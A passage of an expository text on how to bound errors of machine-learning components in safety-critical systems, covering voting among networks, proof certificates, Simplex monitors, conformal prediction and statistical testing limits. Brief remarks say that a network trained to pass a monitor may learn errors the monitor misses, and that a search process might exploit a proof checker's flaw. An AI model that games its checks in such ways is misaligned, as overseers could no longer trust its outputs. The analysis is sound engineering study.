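They also studied a system of two classifiers that skips a decision when the two disagree. It gives a wrong output on at most 2.3% of images and skips about 8%. In a simulation that included attacks, faults and regular restarts, the pair gave no wrong output 96.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the vote of three. As with two separately written programs, this works only if the system can safely do without an answer. A car can usually skip one image of a sign because it reads the sign again in the next, but it cannot keep skipping.

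In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) point out that some mistakes are much more dangerous than others, which a simple error count ignores. For example, reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is much more dangerous than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. They score each kind of mistake by its probability and severity, and give more weight to networks whose mistakes carry less risk. The voter then adds up the weighted probabilities that the networks assign to each sign. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and reduced the number of severe misreadings.

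This method also gives an answer when all three networks name different signs. Suppose the networks have equal weights and assign probabilities to speed limits of 20, 50 and 70. The first assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the third 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The totals are 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9, so the voter chooses 50. A majority vote would give no result, so adding probabilities loses some error detection, as consensus voting does. Gao and colleagues also note that the probabilities a network reports may not match how often it is right.

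### When do two outputs agree?

Redundant computers usually compare their results bit by bit and treat any difference as an error. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* argues that this doesn't work for tasks such as finding objects in a camera image, because several slightly different outputs can all be correct. The outputs have to be compared by meaning, with some variation allowed. The paper also proposes running copies of one network on slightly altered images, for example with a little random noise added, so that comparing their outputs can reveal some of the network's own mistakes as well as hardware faults. This can only help with mistakes that a small change to the image would remove.

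Object detectors draw a box around each object, and different networks draw slightly different boxes. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, treat two boxes as the same object if they have the same label and the area both cover is at least half the area that at least one covers. If two boxes of equal size are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 80 of 120 pixels of width, a ratio of 0.67, so they match. With a shift of 40 pixels, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the voter treats them as two objects.

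The tolerance can also hide an error. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side, and their boxes are 30 pixels apart. If one network finds only the first person and another only the second, the boxes match at 0.54 and the voter counts them as agreeing detections of one person. A stricter threshold would separate the pedestrians but also reject more pairs of boxes that show the same person.

Once the boxes are matched, the voter can accept an object if any network finds it, if at least half do, or only if all do. A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more obstacles, the same tradeoff as for the emergency stop on the press.

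### Which differences helped

Nagao and Machida used images from a driving simulator to compare two sources of variety, giving one network images from up to five cameras and giving one image to up to five networks. For each arrangement, they measured the share of objects on which at least one output was right, which is the most any voting rule could achieve, and the share on which all were right. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

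| Arrangement | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| One network (YOLOv8n), one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| The same network, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Three versions of the YOLO network, one camera | 86.9% | 73.3% |
| Three different architectures, one camera | 94.7% | 64.1% |
| Five different architectures, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% |

Using different architectures helped most. Adding a second network with a different architecture raised the share of objects that at least one network got right to 90.4%, as much as adding four cameras did. But the two networks still shared many errors. Both erred on 9.6% of objects and at least one erred on 27.5%, so their individual error rates add up to about 37%. If their errors were independent, both would err on at most 3.4% of objects.

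An actual vote gained much less than these limits allow. The best single network reached a mean average precision (a standard score from 0 to 1 for object detectors) of 0.588. A vote of four architectures, which accepted objects that at least half of them detected, reached 0.609. Adding a fifth, weaker network lowered the score to 0.559.

Voting across five cameras lowered the score from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 or less. The other cameras were 30 to 60 centimetres from the central one, so the same car appeared at a different place in each image and the boxes often did not match. The researchers also scored every camera against the objects visible from the central one. The experiment is therefore a weak test of different sensors. It did not include radar or laser scanners, which may fail under different conditions from a camera.

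For language models, mixing developers helped most with numerical estimates. Combining one answer from each of five models by different developers gave an average error of 1.45 powers of ten on the estimation problems. The best of those models had an error of 1.70 even after averaging five of its own answers. Some models guessed too high while others guessed too low, often enough for their errors to partly cancel. Errors on multiple-choice questions cannot cancel in this way, which may be why no mixture in these studies beat its best member on them.

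Designers can choose a mixture of models by measuring which errors the models share. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best group would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more information than a more accurate one. Their method adds models one at a time according to how much each contributes to the group. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, it did better than picking the most accurate models. The method needs a sample of questions with known answers, so it can only account for shared errors that appear in that sample.

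None of these experiments varied the training data while keeping the architecture the same. Wen and colleagues did the reverse by training three architectures on the same photographs, and more than a third of the errors still overlapped. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, which may partly reflect shared data, but their analysis could not separate the effect of shared data from that of other things a company's models have in common.

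## Can a separate check limit a learned component's errors?

A CRC detects errors because very few bit strings are valid, so a corrupted one is usually invalid. A model's wrong answers have the same form as its correct ones, so a monitor needs other information to detect them. The strongest is evidence that comes with the answer and that a simple program can verify. Without such evidence, the monitor can use knowledge of what the machine can safely do. The weakest is a statistical judgement about whether the model is likely to be wrong on this input, which includes voting among several models.

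### Answers that come with a certificate

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as matrix products, which can be verified with Freivalds' check. A certificate is the information a model must supply so that a small conventional program can check its answer.

Suppose a network plans routes for a warehouse robot with a radius of 0.4 metres. It proposes a straight path from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and the map shows a pillar with a radius of 0.5 metres centred on (5, 1). The path passes 1 metre from the pillar's centre and the robot needs 0.9, so a separate checker accepts it. If the pillar stood at (5, 0.8), the checker would reject the path. Checking every stretch of the path against every obstacle on the map proves that the robot will hit none of them, however the network found the path. But the checker will accept a path straight through a box that someone left on the floor after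 the map was made.

Mathematics has the most demanding certificates. Working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct after several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted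 it. For two of those checkers, a formal proof also shows that they reject every invalid argument, assuming that set theory itself is sound.

If the proof checker is sound, a model's wrong attempts take time but don't make the final proof less reliable. The checker can have faults too. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Lean's kernel, which checks its proofs, had a flaw until July 2026 that let a malicious program make it accept any theorem, even a false one. An accidental mistake is unlikely to trigger such a flaw, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find it.

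The checker verifies a proof of the statement in the file, which may not be the statement the reader has in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The version looks right but allows zero, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and cannot be proved. A mistake can also make a statement easier to prove, and then the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a statement that is something else.

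A proof checker may verify something other than a paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper.

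Experts had already written and checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other specifications are much harder to check. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

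The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. An obstacle detector therefore cannot supply a certificate, but engineers can still check how the machine acts on the detector's output.

### Safe limits and a fallback

Suppose a learned model controls the speed of a train. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on systems with learned components, describes a separate controller that reads a gyroscope and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. The controller does not need to calculate the correct speed.

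The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, develops this idea into a guarantee. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the safe controller may perform worse, and the monitor can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. A research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), recommends this architecture because realistic systems with learned components cannot yet be completely verified.

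The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a monitor that decides twice a second. Braking immediately takes 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. But if the monitor lets the network act for another half second, and the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s, from which it needs 25.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore reject that command if the obstacle is less than 33.35 metres away.

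The proof that this works is by induction. A state is safe if the safe controller can still avoid a collision from it. The monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another safe state. Otherwise the safe controller takes over, which also leads to a safe state. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one. The proof doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so it holds even if the network is wrong every time.

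The monitor still needs to know where the obstacles are. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) use a laser scanner and a conventional geometric program that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least

$$kx + b,$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.3 metres, the car above would be guaranteed to detect an obstacle 33.35 metres away only if it were at least 0.97 metres tall. The guarantee would not cover a person lying on the road. At 5 m/s, the same calculation gives a distance of 6.35 metres and a minimum height of 0.43 metres, so a slower car can guarantee to stop for smaller obstacles.

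The guarantee also holds only if the scanner works and obstacles stand still or move away from the car. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that crossing traffic remains an open problem.

Their main concern is that such monitors brake too often. An earlier design stopped the car for any obstacle the network had missed anywhere in the field of view, even in another lane. In one of their two changes, when the network proposes an unsafe command, the monitor reports which limit it broke, and the network can propose another before the car brakes. This preserves the guarantee because the new command has to pass the same check.

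The other change is more questionable. The monitor uses the network's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, and if the obstacle is in the next lane, the car only eases off the throttle. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds as long as lane detection is correct. They call the lane and obstacle detectors independent because neither uses the other's output, but in their test system one network produces both outputs from the same images, so fog could cause errors in both. The monitor might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane.

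By their formulas, a faulty driving command can be more likely with the monitor that trusts the lanes than with the earlier one. If both detectors fail and each fault passes to the next stage of the system with probability ½, the command is faulty with probability 0.75 without a monitor, 0.5 with the earlier monitor and 0.625 with the one that trusts the lanes. Bansal and colleagues argue that faulty lane detection would be dangerous anyway and that the earlier guarantee did not cover it either.

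A limit can also be wrong. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. One of its monitors treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as its designers specified, triggered a reset that blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

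Some designers also train the safety check. One example is a neural certificate, a network whose output is supposed to show that a controller is safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a monitor relying on such a network has no correctness guarantee unless someone proves that the network satisfies the conditions for a certificate.

### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

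When no rule or limit can catch a mistake, a monitor has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. The simplest way is to reject any answer whose reported probability is below a threshold. If the model is well calibrated, answers it reports with 97% probability are right 97% of the time, but it can still be wrong every time on some inputs. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. A threshold catches these failures only if the detector reports low confidence in those cases. Strict voting, another confidence test, can also miss errors that the models repeat.

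Other monitors try to detect inputs unlike the training data, usually by comparing the network's internal representation of a new input with its representations of known ones. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so a monitor may fail to distinguish a new kind of object from known ones. Their report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If it used no other feature, it would represent a bear on grass as it does an ordinary dog, and a monitor that used the same features would raise no alarm.

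The system may also need to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, such as daylight and good weather. If that detector is a learned component, it will make errors too. Attackers can also exploit learned components. According to the National Academies, the best networks have not achieved much more than 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test in which an attacker makes small changes to images.

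A monitor's average accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors it catches. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The monitor rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 60 of the 9,900 right ones. It has judged 9,900 answers correctly, so its accuracy is 99%, but its miss probability is 40%. A monitor that accepted every answer would catch no errors and also have an accuracy of 99%.

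Measured coverage can also mislead if the errors used in testing differ from those in service. Suppose testers collect 1,000 wrong answers, of which 975 come from blacked-out images and 25 from clear images that the network misread. The monitor catches all 975 and 15 of the 25, so its measured coverage is 99%. In service the camera almost never goes black, so nearly all the errors are misreadings and coverage is about 60%. For a network that errs once in 100 hours, the rate of undetected errors is then 4 × 10⁻³ per hour, forty times the rate at 99% coverage.

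The coverage is low on the errors that matter because the monitor and the network tend to fail on the same images. This tendency is the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, with the monitor as the second version. A monitor that uses a different sensor may fail in different situations, but designers have to measure its coverage on the network's errors to know. If developers then train the network to pass the monitor's checks, the measurement no longer applies, because the network may learn to make errors that the monitor doesn't detect.

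### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence to build a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee does not assume that the confidence is accurate.

The designer needs *n* calibration examples with known answers that the network did not see in training. Each gets a score, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the network did badly. To allow an error rate of α, the designer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

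$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than this threshold. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration images and α is 1%, so *k* is 990. If the 990th score is 0.85, the set contains every answer the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives "no obstacle" 0.90 and "obstacle" 0.10, the set contains only "no obstacle" and the car drives on. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, the set contains both answers and the car slows down.

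The proof assumes only that the new image is *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The set leaves out the right answer only if that score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This bound holds however poor the network is, but a poor network returns larger sets, so the car slows down more often.

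An undetected error can occur only when the set leaves out the right answer, so it happens on at most 1% of images. This limit is an average over all images, so if one image in 100 contains a person, the set could leave out "obstacle" on every one of those without breaking the guarantee. The designer can calibrate separately on images of people, which gives a 1% limit for people as a group, but wheelchair users could still account for most of the errors. A 1% limit for wheelchair users would require calibration images of them, and the same is true of every other group, including groups the designer didn't anticipate.

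Guaranteeing a small error rate also requires a lot of data. If α is smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), *k* is larger than *n*, and the set has to contain every possible answer. An α of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires at least 9,999 labelled examples, and 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion. The guarantee holds only on average over the choice of calibration images. With 999 images and α at 1%, the true error rate of a particular calibrated system can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

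Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose 5% of the calibration images show fog, and the prediction set leaves out the right answer on 0.5% of clear images and 10.5% of foggy ones. The average is 1%, as the guarantee requires. In a month when half the images are foggy, the rate is 5.5%, and on a day of continuous fog it is 10.5%. The National Academies describe the same kind of change in medicine, when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Consecutive video frames are also not exchangeable with separately collected calibration images, because a misread image is often followed by several similar ones.

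### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The other is simple and hard-wired, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

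Let *p* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. It is perfect with probability 1 − *q*. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p \times q.$$

Both channels can fail on a demand only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then *p*, the probability that the complex channel fails on the demand, times *q*, the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The two can be multiplied because the events are independent once *p* and *q* are known, since imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel and doesn't vary between demands. If *p* is 10⁻³ and *q* is 10⁻², the bound is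 10⁻⁵.

Two imperfect channels tend to fail together on hard demands. But whether a design is fault-free does not depend on how hard a demand is, so the bound needs no covariance term.

The number *q* is the probability that the simple channel has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. If *q* is 10⁻², we would expect one of every 100 simple channels developed in the same way to have a fault and the other 99 never to fail. A particular power station has one kind or the other, so its probability of failure is either zero or some value up to 10⁻³. The 10⁻⁵ limit applies to the average over the two cases.

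Nobody knows *p* and *q* exactly, and uncertainty about them can reintroduce dependence. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements, in which case *p* is 10⁻⁴ and *q* is 10⁻³. Otherwise *p* is 10⁻² and *q* is 10⁻¹. Multiplying *p* by *q* within each case and then averaging gives the correct result, about 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the average *p* (about 1.1 × 10⁻³) by the average *q* (about 1.1 × 10⁻²) gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor of more than eight. Nearly all of the correct result comes from the case in which *p* and *q* are both high.

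Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term *C*, the probability of a mistake that affects both channels, and assuming that both then fail. The bound becomes approximately

$$C + p \times q.$$

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, which makes the total 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the example above. Reducing *p* and *q* to 10⁻⁴ each would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. They concede that their method may be too crude for systems that need much lower rates.

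Another approach, which Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) develop further in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, avoids *C* by using our confidence in bounds on *p* and *q*. If we are 95% confident that *p* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *q* is below 10⁻⁴, we can be at least 85% confident that the system fails with probability below 10⁻⁸, because the two doubts add up to at most 15% however they are related. This does not give an overall probability of failure, because it leaves open how likely failure is within the remaining 15% of doubt.

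A mechanically checked proof can reduce *q* but not to zero, because its specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, although nobody had experience of estimating such a number. A single failure in testing the finished simple channel disproves its perfection, and the channel then needs replacing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, require only a "quasi-perfect" channel. If such a channel fails with a tiny probability ε, the bound grows by at most ε.

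The same reasoning applies to a network with a simple verified monitor, and so to the Simplex arrangement. If the network makes dangerous mistakes at a rate *F* per hour, the rate of undetected errors is at most

$$M + F \times q,$$

where *M* is the rate of failures in anything that the two share, such as a sensor. Shared logic can also be at fault. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in others. A faulty fuel computer had failed to get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think that the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The same mistaken idea of when a fuel computer was healthy had disabled both the pumping and the warning.

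This bound gives no benefit for a trained monitor. Nobody could claim that such a monitor makes no mistakes, so *q* is 1 and the limit on undetected errors is no better than the network's error rate. A simple verified monitor gives a real but limited gain. If the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours, *q* is 10⁻³, and a shared laser scanner gives bad data once in a million hours, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even with a *q* of 10⁻⁴, the smallest value in Littlewood and Rushby's range, the system would meet aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ only if the network made a dangerous mistake at most once in 100,000 hours and the shared parts never failed.

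## How much testing would support a claimed bound?

The bound for a network with a verified monitor contains *F*, the rate at which the network makes dangerous mistakes. Engineers can calculate how often a code misses errors, but they have to measure *F*. The smaller *F* is, the longer the measurement takes, and even a test with no failures cannot show that *F* is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It then completes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean test leaves plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

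$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After *n* failure-free trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability *p* is below 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation holds because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can say only that its risk is below about 3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% limit is 4.7/*n*.

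A component with a failure probability above 3/*n* would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, but this does not mean a component that passes has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose 99 of every 100 components sent for testing have a failure probability of exactly 3/*n* and the other never fails. About five of the 99 bad components pass along with the good one, so most components that pass are bad.

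The same calculation works for hours of operation. To support a failure rate below λ per hour, a system has to run for about 3/λ hours without failing.

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

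The last column assumes that all 1,000 units are identical, meet realistic and different situations, and stay unchanged throughout the test.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. To distinguish such a system reliably from one ten times worse, testers would have to wait for about three failures, or 342 years.

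Testers could instead fix each fault they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the program would need 17 fixes to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and finding the last of those faults would take about 22 billion test cases. Even if the program handled only one input a minute in service and testing ran 1,000 times faster, those test cases would take 42 years.

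Progress slows as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

Voting among several versions lets each version meet a modest target, but the failure rate of the whole system then depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ per execution and run once a second. Testers can support that figure for one version with 3 million executions without a failure, which takes 35 days. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the rate anywhere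 between zero and about 10⁻² per hour.

The probability that two versions fail together is not multiplied by any other small number in the formula. A system can therefore meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if its rate of coincident failures is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and measuring that rate takes as long as testing a single system to the same level.

Testers can also mistake a short test with no coincident failures for evidence of independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate of coincident failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test still has a 92% chance of showing none. Testers who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their students' programs failed often enough for coincidences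 to appear. An experiment on much better programs would show no coincidences whether or not the failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli also considered a formula that would predict coincident failures from quantities that testers can measure. To confirm such a formula at these rates, researchers would have to test many sets of versions for more than 100,000 years each. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, both unappealing. Researchers could relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or stop trying to show by experiment that a system meets it. This reasoning doesn't depend on who or what produced the versions, so it applies equally to several neural networks that vote, or to a network and a trained monitor.

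### Can other evidence replace testing?

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much this knowledge can add, using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least *t* further hours without one is

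$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first, the same order of magnitude as the rule of three gives. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe before the test begins that the system will last a million hours.

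Such a belief needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual kinds too weak. If a development method has met its target in all *n* previous projects and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, even assuming the new project resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof can also contain a mistake or start from a wrong specification. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Engineers might well build a system that fails less than once in a billion hours, but they wouldn't know they had until it had been in service for a very long time.

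Other authors often say this paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can claim, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available. They also noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about the test itself matter more, including doubts about the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right.

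For a network that detects pedestrians, the oracle is usually people's labels on the images. Suppose the network is wrong on one image in 100,000 and the labels are wrong on one in 1,000. In a test of a million images, about ten of the disagreements come from the network and about 1,000 from the labels, so somebody has to re-examine them all. If the labeller overlooked the same distant pedestrian as the network, there is no disagreement and the test counts the answer as correct.

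### Conservative Bayesian inference

Hardly any assessor could justify a complete prior belief, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only part of this belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many complete prior beliefs fit this statement, and CBI uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

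Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is below *p*, which is higher than ε, and the test shows no failures. In the least favourable case, a good system is only just good enough, with a rate of exactly ε, while a bad one is just above *p*, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable system. A system at ε is then about *e*^((*p* − ε)*n*) times as likely to pass *n* clean trials as a system at *p*. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, the odds that the claim is true after the test are at least

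$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}.$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Suppose a company aims for a rate 100 times lower and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is 90% confident before the test that its cars meet its goal, it starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a fatality, while the rule of three requires 275 million. If the company is only 10% confident, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

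The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior confidence, so the result is only as good as the reasons for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, if it doesn't use machine learning and engineers can verify it by conventional means. Such a subsystem resembles the "possibly perfect" channel that Littlewood and Rushby proposed for reactors. It would be much harder to justify 90% confidence that an unmonitored network causes less than one death in nine billion miles.

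Under these assumptions, no amount of failure-free driving supports claiming a failure rate below the goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. Failures also add more to the required mileage than they do under classical statistics. To show that cars with 43 deaths on their record are 20% safer than human drivers, the classical method requires 5 billion miles and CBI with 90% prior confidence requires 79 billion.

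The method is most useful for modest targets. For a farm or factory vehicle with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a claimed limit of 10⁻³, 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets its goal reduces the required testing from about 3,000 failure-free miles to about 830. Designers can also structure a plant so that its software needs to meet only a modest target. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s under which no safety-critical software could claim a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A simulator can run the 30,000 failure-free demands that would support a claim of 10⁻⁴.

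An assessor who tries to be cautious may still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable belief for one question, such as the expected failure rate, is not the least favourable for another, such as the confidence in a limit. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even conservative use of a safety monitor's logs can support dangerously optimistic claims if the logs record each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger.

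### What 271 million driverless miles show

According to a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues use this study for comparison.

Showing that self-driving cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would have about 43. A count of 43 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the difference of 11 is only 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence.

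By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with no human driver. Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, and estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. That is about 183 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. With so many crashes, chance has little effect on the result.

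The comparison depends more on the human benchmark, which Waymo built from police reports. The company raised the injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report, and adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Even if the benchmark were double the true human rate, Waymo's cars would still have had fewer than half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

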